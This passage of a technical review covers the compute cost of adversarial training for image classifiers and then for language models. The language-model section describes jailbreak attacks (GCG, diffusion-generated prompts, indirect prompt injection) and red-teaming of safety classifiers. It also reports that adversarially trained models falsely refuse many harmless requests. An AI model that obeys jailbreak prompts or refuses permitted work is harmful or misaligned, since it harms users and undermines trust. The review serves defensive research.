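An ordinary training update needs one forward pass, which computes the network's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass, so training against a K-step attack takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. By this count, which Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) use in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, a ten-step attack requires 11 times as much computation. They also mention an ImageNet network that another team trained on 128 GPUs against a 30-step attack, which required 31 times as much.

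The K + 1 count is a little too high. A full backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the input. An attack needs only the input gradient, which costs about one forward pass. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore count in units of one forward pass:

- An ordinary update costs 1 + 2 = 3 units.
- Ten attack steps cost 10 × (1 + 1) = 20 units.
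- The update on the attacked images costs another 3 units.

The total is 23 units, or 7.7 times an ordinary update. TRADES also uses the network's predictions on the unaltered images, which brings the total to 27 units, or 9 times an ordinary update. Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes for training against a seven-step attack. That is a factor of 6.9, between the 5.7 that the finer count gives for this attack and the 8 that the simpler count gives.

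The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer PGD steps. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, uses three instead of ten on ImageNet, which lowers the K + 1 count from 11 to 4.

### More data and larger networks

The attack multiplies the computation needed for training, which already grows with the size of the network and the number of images. On ImageNet, training a ResNet-152 took Shafahi and colleagues 2.4 times as long as training a ResNet-50, and raised both clean and robust accuracy by about four points. Bartoldson and colleagues' record CIFAR-10 network processed 500 million images during training, compared with 5 million in 100 passes through the original training set.

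Preparing the data can take more computation than the training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes the adversarial training of CLIP, a model that links images with text, on ImageNet. Training the smaller version took about 10 hours on one A100 GPU. Generating captions for the images with the larger of two captioning models took about 10 days on two of these GPUs, or 48 times as many GPU-hours. Training the larger version of CLIP took about 6 days on four GPUs, 58 times as many GPU-hours as the smaller one. The larger version needs only about five times as much computation per image, so the two training runs probably differed in other ways too.

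### Free adversarial training

Early attempts to cut the cost targeted the attack. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass for the weight update can also supply the gradient for the attack at almost no extra cost. Their "free" adversarial training works as follows:

1. Run the network on a batch of perturbed images, and compute the gradients for the weights and the pixels in a single backward pass.
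2. Update the weights with the first gradient.
3. Move each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the perturbation to the budget.
4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had m updates. Then take a new batch, and start from the last perturbation.

Without the repeats, each image would get only one attack step. To keep the total number of updates the same, the method makes m times fewer passes through the dataset. The table gives results for a WideResNet at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured under 100-step PGD.

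| Dataset | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| CIFAR-10 | Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.2% | 785 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.3% | 5,418 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 78.8% | 0.0% | 811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Free, m = 8 | 62.1% | 25.6% | 780 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, 7 steps | 59.9% | 22.5% | 5,157 |

Free training was less successful on ImageNet. With perturbations of up to 4/255, a ResNet-50 with free training reached 60.2% clean and 31.8% robust accuracy in 3,016 minutes, while training against just two PGD steps gave 64.1% and 36.3% in 10,435 minutes. A ResNet-152 with free training nearly matched the PGD-trained ResNet-50's accuracy, but it took 2.4 times as long to train as the ResNet-50 with free training. This shrank the reduction in training time relative to PGD from about 70% to about 30%.

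### One attack step from a random start

A year later, *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to training on FGSM examples, which researchers had abandoned in favour of PGD. Its one change was to start the attack from a random perturbation within the budget. The attack then takes a single step of 1.25ε and clips the result. Each update needs two forward-backward passes, one for the attack and one for the weights.

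They also borrowed two general techniques for fast training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, which reduces the number of passes through the data (epochs), and half-precision arithmetic. The table shows how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Method | Epochs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps, original version | 205 | 4,966 |
| PGD, 7 steps, with fast training | 10 | 17.5 |
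| Free, m = 8, with fast training | 80 | 17.4 |
| Single step, with fast training | 15 | 6.3 |

Most of the speed-up comes from faster training techniques rather than the change of attack. These techniques made PGD training about 280 times faster, although the original also used a different network. Switching to the single-step attack made it only a further 2.8 times faster. The two methods are equally accurate only at this modest target. With longer runs, PGD training reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while single-step training reached 46.1% in 12 minutes. On ImageNet at 2/255, single-step training matched the 43% robust accuracy of free training in 12 hours instead of 52, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

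When training is this fast, testing takes more computation than training. Wong and colleagues tested their networks with 50 PGD steps from each of ten random starts, which takes up to 5 million gradient calculations for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 1.5 million for fifteen epochs of single-step training. Bartoldson and colleagues reduced the computation for testing by using a 40-step PGD attack for most of their measurements, which gives accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack. Half precision also saves computation but is riskier, since *Quality Text, Robust Vision* found attacks significantly weaker in 16-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic.

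### Catastrophic overfitting

When Wong and colleagues left out the random start, their network finished with 85.2% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD. The same happened with a random start and a step of 2ε. They named this failure "catastrophic overfitting". Unlike robust overfitting, it is sudden, and the network loses nearly all resistance to multi-step attacks within about one epoch. Stopping just before the collapse preserved 38.9% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.1%.

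Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such collapse on CIFAR-10. The network learned to resist FGSM, the attack used in training, without becoming robust. Its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%.

This is possible because FGSM is sure to find the worst perturbation only if the loss has the same gradient everywhere within the budget, as a linear function does. Training can therefore reduce the training loss by making the loss surface more curved, so that following the gradient at x leads to a point with low loss while nearby points still have high loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this curvature with gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point within the budget. Gradient alignment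 is 1 for a linear loss, and it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse.

The collapse also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One of the filters had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that varied perturbations were not essential, although Wong and colleagues had thought that random starts help by adding variety. When they trained against PGD but forced every pixel to change by exactly +ε or −ε, robust accuracy was 50.6%, practically the same as the 50.5% from ordinary PGD training.

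They attribute the benefit of a random start to shorter perturbations, over which a linear approximation is more accurate. After clipping, the typical perturbation at 8/255 has the same Euclidean length as one that changes every pixel by about 7/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start. The random start prevented the collapse only for budgets up to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was again 0%.

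Their remedy, GradAlign, adds one minus the gradient alignment to the loss as a penalty. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255. But the penalty depends on a gradient, so training has to differentiate through the gradient calculation, which makes it about three times as slow as FGSM training. By the K + 1 count, that is about as much computation as training against five PGD steps. Later researchers have therefore looked for ways to get the same protection with less computation.

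### SORA

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found a warning signal that takes almost no extra computation. Single-step training already computes the input gradient at the start of the attack, and the backward pass for the weight update can supply the gradient at the attacked image. The cosine of the angle between these gradients, which they call PertAlign, measures how much the loss surface bends along the attack. In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign began to drop about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

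They also found that a collapsed network resists only perturbations of certain sizes. In a network trained at 8/255, accuracy against FGSM was low for steps of 2/255 but high for steps of 6/255. SORA therefore varies the step size and adapts it to the shape of the loss.

Suppose the loss along the attack direction is a parabola. Let v be the slope after a step of size α, as a fraction of the slope at the start. If the slope falls from 1 to v over a distance α, it reaches zero, and the loss its peak, at α/(1 − v). SORA uses this formula with a fixed numerator and an upper limit:

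α\* = min(2ε, 0.02/(1 − v)), or 2ε if v is at least 1.

At ε = 8/255, a nearly straight loss with v = 0.9 gives the maximum step of 16/255. With v = 0.5 the step is about 10/255, and with v = 0 it is about 5/255. Each training update works as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget, and compute the input gradient g there.
2. Move each colour value in the direction of its gradient's sign, by a random amount between 0 and α\*.
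3. Clip the result to the valid range of colours. It need not stay within ε of the original image.
4. Run a backward pass on the attacked images, which gives both the weight update and a second input gradient, g′.
5. Calculate the new slope ratio from g and g′, add it to a moving average v with a weight of 5%, and use v to set α\* for the next batch.

SORA avoids extra passes by using the value from earlier batches, so it takes about as much computation as FGSM with a random start. Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings on every dataset. The table shows results at 8/255 for PathMNIST (a set of medical images) and a 100-class version of ImageNet. N-FGSM uses larger random starts without clipping, and AAER penalises attacked images whose loss is lower than the original's.

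| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

Teymourian and colleagues ran the competing methods with the best settings from those methods' own papers, which may not suit medical images. They also searched for better settings, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets.

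The adaptive step size matters most on difficult data. Removing it reduced accuracy on PathMNIST under a ten-step PGD attack from 45.6% to 17.2%. Drawing the step sizes at random made almost no difference on that dataset (45.6% against 45.4%), although Teymourian and colleagues emphasise the value of varying them. On CIFAR-10, α\* stayed at its maximum after the first few batches, so the adaptation had almost no effect.

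### Comparing cost at equal AutoAttack accuracy

Papers on fast training usually use different networks, schedules and hardware, so their training times are hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each for 100 epochs on the original data alone. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

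| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | GPU minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| GAT | 85.1% | 49.2% | 48 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |

GAT, LIET and NuAT are newer single-step methods with safeguards against catastrophic overfitting. Free training reaches the same AutoAttack accuracy as plain PGD training in 28% of the time, but its clean accuracy is ten points lower.

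Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the methods above do so only when compared with plain PGD. Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights as the final network, adds six points to PGD's robust accuracy with almost no extra computation. Pan and Yao say they applied it to every method, but their separate entry for PGD with weight averaging implies that the plain version lacked it. PGD with weight averaging, in the last row, is therefore the fairer comparison. LIET takes 37% as long to train, and its robust accuracy is half a point lower. GAT takes 41% as long, and its robust accuracy is 1.3 points lower, but its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher.

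Some fast methods are also unreliable. The AutoAttack accuracy of single-step training with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the three runs. ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25 points, so at least one run probably collapsed. Repeating failed runs uses up much of the computation that these methods save.

Because the benchmark trains every method for 100 epochs, it also does not show how quickly each could reach a given accuracy. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, PGD training needed fewer epochs than single-step training to reach 45% accuracy, which reduced PGD's computational disadvantage. The benchmark does not include SORA, so there is no comparison of its computational cost with that of these methods under the same conditions.

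### Fine-tuning part of a pretrained network

Starting from a pretrained network avoids training from scratch, but each adversarial update still takes as much computation as before. Training a large network can also exceed a GPU's memory, because it stores gradients and other running values for every weight.

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, reduce this storage with a method, SAFT. It runs one epoch of adversarial training and adds up the size of each weight's gradient. It then selects the 5% of weights with the largest totals from the network's main layers and freezes all the others. An older alternative, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The table compares the two methods on a vision transformer with 85 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

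| Method | Share of weights trained | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Peak memory | Hours for 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 100% | 85.0% | 41.2% | 6.55 GiB | 4.86 |
| LoRA | 5.5% | 79.5% | 38.6% | 6.13 GiB | 7.08 |
| SAFT | 3.6% | 82.6% | 41.6% | 5.58 GiB | 4.84 |

SAFT reduces peak memory by 15% but saves almost no time, because the backward pass still computes every weight's gradient and then discards most of the gradients. The hours in the table leave out the selection epoch, and including it would make SAFT slightly slower than training all the weights. That epoch also requires a running total for every weight, so it may use about as much memory as full training.

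SAFT's selection of weights gave 44.4% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with only 11.9% when 5% of the weights were chosen at random. On Tiny-ImageNet, SAFT reached 14.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 14.9% for full training and 4.9% for LoRA. Wang and colleagues expect SAFT to save more memory on larger networks.

None of these adapted transformers is especially robust for the amount of computation used to train it. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a much smaller ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack after well under an hour of training, though possibly on different hardware.

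Developers can also shift some of the computation from training to test time, when the model is used. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra test-time computation can make vision-language models more robust if their training has prepared them for it. Its experiments mostly used smaller models, and the extra computation must be repeated for every query.

### How robustness grows with compute

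Bartoldson and colleagues studied how much robustness more computation can buy on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the test loss, which combines errors on ordinary and attacked images:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term is the loss due to a network that is too small, and the second is the loss due to too little data. E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images.

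The computation needed for training is proportional to network size (N) times the number of images (D), so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger network means fewer images. If the images are high quality, the two should grow at about the same rate. For example, ten times the computation is best used to train a network about three times as large on about three times as many images. If the images are poor, more of the computation should go to a larger network.

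By this rule, the previous record network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and it reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point higher. The smaller network also takes less computation to run. Their own record of 73.7% took more than 10²¹ floating-point operations.

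They estimate that matching people's accuracy of about 90% on attacked images would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. That is about a billion times as much computation as their record run, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of 2024. The estimate assumes that generated images are as good as real ones, and it extrapolates far beyond the data, which come from a single type of network. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, the run would need about a million times the computation of the record run. Better methods can need much less computation. For example, MeanSparse made the record network more robust without retraining it.

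Larger models also seem to resist milder disturbances better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the average attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. The attacks were random perturbations, masks and image corruptions rather than worst-case changes within a budget.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation language models of different sizes need to reach the same level of robustness. The target was a success rate of at most 10% for GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search over pieces of text, with ordinary accuracy staying within two points of its starting value. The computation needed, including the search for adversarial examples, grew roughly as the 0.6th power of model size, so a model ten times as large needs about four times as much. A larger model needs more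 computation per training round but fewer examples.

Pretraining compute grows at least in proportion to model size, so adversarial training takes up a shrinking share of total compute as models grow. In this study, training against a weaker attack that used random tokens took less compute, but no model trained this way reached the target at any size.

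## Do the same relations hold for language models?

Adversarial training reduced the clean accuracy of text classifiers slightly or not at all in tests. Generative language models trained in a similar way kept most of their exam scores but refused many more harmless requests. Separate classifiers that screen conversations for a narrow range of dangerous content have resisted most attacks while blocking few ordinary conversations.

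### Adversarial risk for text

No norm ball contains exactly the texts that mean the same thing as a given text. A translation, for example, can change every word and keep the meaning. Researchers therefore define the permitted changes in other ways, such as adding a few words at the end or rewording the whole text. Someone then has to judge whether the correct answer has changed.

For a text classifier, adversarial risk keeps its usual meaning. For a generative model, which writes open-ended answers, the main concern is jailbreaks, prompts that get a safety-trained model to give a harmful answer. The generative model's adversarial risk is the share of harmful requests for which at least one permitted prompt produces such an answer. Researchers call the measured share the attack success rate.

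Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain that the model only has to avoid harmful output, so its responses to different versions of a prompt can differ. This requirement is closer to the error-region definition than to the label-based one, because a judge assesses each answer directly instead of comparing it with an original label.

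For language models, standard risk corresponds to both lost capability (worse answers to ordinary questions) and false refusals (refusals of harmless requests). False refusals matter because a model that refuses everything has zero adversarial risk, just as a constant classifier has no boundary error.

A written document can define what counts as harmful. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used it to generate training examples. Researchers mostly use another language model to judge whether attacks succeed, and its errors affect the results. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared such judges with human votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was not harmful. Three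 general chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

False alarms add up when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 independent harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false "success". *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case where the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms.

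Disguising a harmful request can also make a model less likely to answer it well. Sharma and colleagues paid people to attack their system, then tried a sample of the prompts on a model without safety training. That model gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because the attackers had changed what the questions meant. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that two disguising techniques lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% with one technique and 32% with the other.

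### Text classifiers

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers for six tasks, including spam filtering and rating film reviews. Their main attack was GCG, the gradient-guided text search mentioned earlier, which added ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of each text. Two of the tasks include an instruction to ignore any added text, so the attack can't change the correct answer. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand.

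Their attack success rate is computed only on texts that the classifier got right before the attack, so it estimates the boundary error divided by the clean accuracy.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

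Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 more training texts and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose.

The kind of attack probably explains why accuracy did not fall. GCG leaves the original text intact, so a classifier that ignores the added tokens can be both accurate and robust. In addition, at least a fifth of the examples in each round were clean.

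Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness but more computation in total. When the attack was changed to add tokens slightly before the end of the text, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones kept less. No model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning.

For every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation as before to keep a 2% success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack, but this extrapolates beyond the models they tested.

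### Perturbing embeddings and activations instead of words

Searching over text takes a lot of computation because a gradient can only suggest which tokens to replace, and the attack then has to try the candidates. R2D2, an adversarial training method that uses GCG, tries 512 candidates in each of five steps. Embeddings are lists of numbers, so they can move directly along the gradient. FreeLB used this for text classification, and Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied it to generative models. Their method, CAT, works as follows:

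1. Take a harmful request and move each token's embedding within a small ℓ2 ball, using ten gradient steps that make a particular harmful answer more likely.
2. Update the model so that, on the perturbed request, a refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
3. Train on ordinary conversations too, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

A variant, CAPO, drops the third step and uses a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

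One embedding attack takes 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's text search. Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes as CAPO over a whole training run. The difference in GPU time may be much smaller, as *MixAT* (2025) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model took 128 GPU-hours with R2D2 and about 13 with CAT.

Harmful requests make up only about an eighth of CAT's training data, so the attack roughly doubles the computation for fine-tuning, based on the pass counts of Xhonneux and colleagues. In contrast, a ten-step attack on every training image multiplies the computation for training by 8 to 11.

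Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's activations, the values its internal layers compute. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) does this with PGD under an ℓ2 budget.

Perturbations are thus again limited to a norm ball, but most points in it do not correspond to any text, so robustness inside the ball has to carry over to real prompts. With CAT, GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 5% on Gemma 2B and from 87.5% to 17.5% on Mistral 7B. Across versions of Gemma, robustness to embedding attacks correlated almost perfectly with robustness to GCG, but the reported p-value implies that only four versions were compared.

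Theory also offers some support. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses the transfer from embeddings to text in a simplified model. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related result that training against added text of one length can protect against quadratically longer additions.

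Robustness transfers less well to reworded requests. An attack that uses another language model to rewrite each request repeatedly succeeded on 90% of requests against Mistral 7B before CAT and still succeeded on 77.5% after it. MixAT therefore starts many of its embedding perturbations from reworded requests instead of the originals.

### Exam scores hold up, but false refusals rise

*MixAT* compares these methods on larger models. The attack success rate in the table is the share of 40 harmful requests on which at least one of several attacks worked. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that tests for false refusals.

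| Model | Adversarial training | Attack success | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | none | 100% | 56.2% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 67.5% | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 15.0% | 55.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 90.0% | 60.8% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 82.5% | 58.0% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 25.0% | 59.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | none | 100% | 81.1% | 98.8% |
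| Qwen2.5 32B | CAT | 82.5% | 79.7% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MixAT | 7.5% | 80.7% | 47.2% |

MMLU scores fall by less than three points in every case, but most of the trained models refuse about half or more of the harmless requests. Exam scores alone would therefore suggest that adversarial training has almost no downside. They also understate the loss of capability. MixAT lowered Llama 3's score for open-ended conversation from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100.

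Easy tests can also miss false refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues tried 40 simple requests, such as asking for a story. After CAT, Gemma and Mistral answered all of them, but Phi-3-mini answered only 65%. The usual MMLU test leaves out chat formatting. When Xhonneux and colleagues sent the models 5,700 MMLU questions as chat messages, the original Zephyr refused none, the version trained with CAT refused 217, and the one trained with R2D2 refused 308.

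Some of these refusals come from a misleading pattern in the training data, where most of the harmful requests were commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked politely. It also answered a politely worded dangerous request, so the same pattern caused both kinds of error.

LAT proved difficult to tune in the *MixAT* team's own training runs. With one loss, Zephyr still answered 93% of the XSTest requests, but at least one attack worked on 97.5% of harmful requests. With another, those figures fell to 38% and 52.5%, and the MMLU score dropped to 22.9%, slightly below random guessing. A released Llama 3 model trained with LAT did better, but the team could not reproduce its results.

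MixAT also proved vulnerable to a later attack. Hu and colleagues tested a MixAT version of Llama 3 with prompts written by a diffusion language model, which can generate a likely prompt from a given harmful answer. This attack succeeded on 77% of harmful requests, while none of the four other attacks exceeded 4%. As with images, the known attacks had given only a lower bound on adversarial risk.

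Hu and colleagues' method, DAT, adds such prompts to the training data and then perturbs their embeddings. At least one attack still worked on 36% of requests. The comparison favours DAT because the same kind of generator supplied both its training prompts and the strongest test attack. With DAT, XSTest compliance fell from 66% to 46%, about as much as with CAT, and the MMLU score didn't change. Hu and colleagues measured much lower compliance for the original Llama 3 than *MixAT* did, so the two papers' compliance figures aren't comparable.

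Some false refusals are not necessary for robustness. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) describes a change to how Llama 3 chooses its next token. The change lowered the model's average refusal rate on three sets of harmless requests from 32.6% to 16.6%. The model still refused 99.1% of malicious requests, compared with 99.3% before, though the test did not include attacks tailored to the new method.

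*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between false refusals and harmful answers across 21 models. But those models differ in many ways, so a trade-off could still exist within each one, as with the image classifiers in Bunzel's survey.

Adversarial training may reduce a model's other abilities less when the threat is narrower. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Adversarial fine-tuning made Gemini 2.5 more resistant to these attacks, and the developers considered any loss of core abilities acceptable. The comparison was with Gemini 2.0, so other differences between the models may also have affected the results.

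### Classifiers that screen conversations

A separate classifier can block harmful exchanges without changing the generative model. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained two, one for prompts and one for answers, on examples generated from their constitution, including automatically generated attacks. On a test of jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons information, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of attempts on its own and 95% with the classifiers.

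Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary conversations (about 19 of 5,000), and running the system took 23.7% more computation. The increase in refusals was larger for chemistry questions. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of human attacks but refused far more often.

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later compared four systems. The exchange classifier evaluates each answer together with its prompt. The cascade runs a small classifier first and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The production system's first stage is a linear classifier that uses the generative model's activations, which takes almost no extra computation.

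| System | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The production system has the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on a single success, which is too little evidence to show that the system is more robust than the cascade. Experts working outside the main test also used automated tools and substantial effort to find attacks that worked across the cascade's target questions.

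These refusal rates are not directly comparable with the much higher rates on XSTest. XSTest consists entirely of requests chosen to provoke false refusals, whereas ordinary traffic contains few of them. The classifiers also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while a model trained to refuse has to recognise many kinds of harm. A fair comparison would test both defences on the same attacks and the same harmless requests.

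Safety training usually includes adversarial versions of harmful requests only, so it does not directly protect against disguises that make harmless requests look dangerous. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a screening classifier trained on disguised versions of both harmful and harmless requests, so that it does not learn to treat complicated formatting as a sign of bad intent.

### Which image findings have a tested counterpart?

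The adjustable trade-off also holds for language models. *MixAT* describes fine-tuning with LoRA and then multiplying the added matrices by a factor between 0 and 1.5. Larger factors lowered attack success, but factors above 1 made the model markedly less useful by causing false refusals. The factor works much like the weight in TRADES, except that developers can change it after training.

More data also improves robustness. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of generated prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion attack fell from 54% to 22%. XSTest compliance stayed near 40%, so the extra harmful prompts did not reduce false refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers caught more attacks at a fixed rate of false alarms when they were larger or trained on more data.

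Single-step training has had only a small test. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with one attack step instead of ten. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points, slightly more than with ten steps, and exam scores also fell somewhat more. A test of one model under one attack is not enough to show whether catastrophic overfitting is a risk for language models. The effect of the perturbation budget is also unclear, because Xhonneux and colleagues report in the main text that a larger ε increases robustness and lowers exam scores, but describe the opposite in the appendix.

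The theorems about inherent trade-offs apply to language models only by analogy, because they require a known distribution and a fixed set of perturbations, and open-ended conversation has neither. A chemist and a poisoner could type the same question, so some errors may be unavoidable for any system that sees only the text. The experiments above do not measure how many errors are unavoidable, or test whether adversarial training makes a language model's answers easier to explain.
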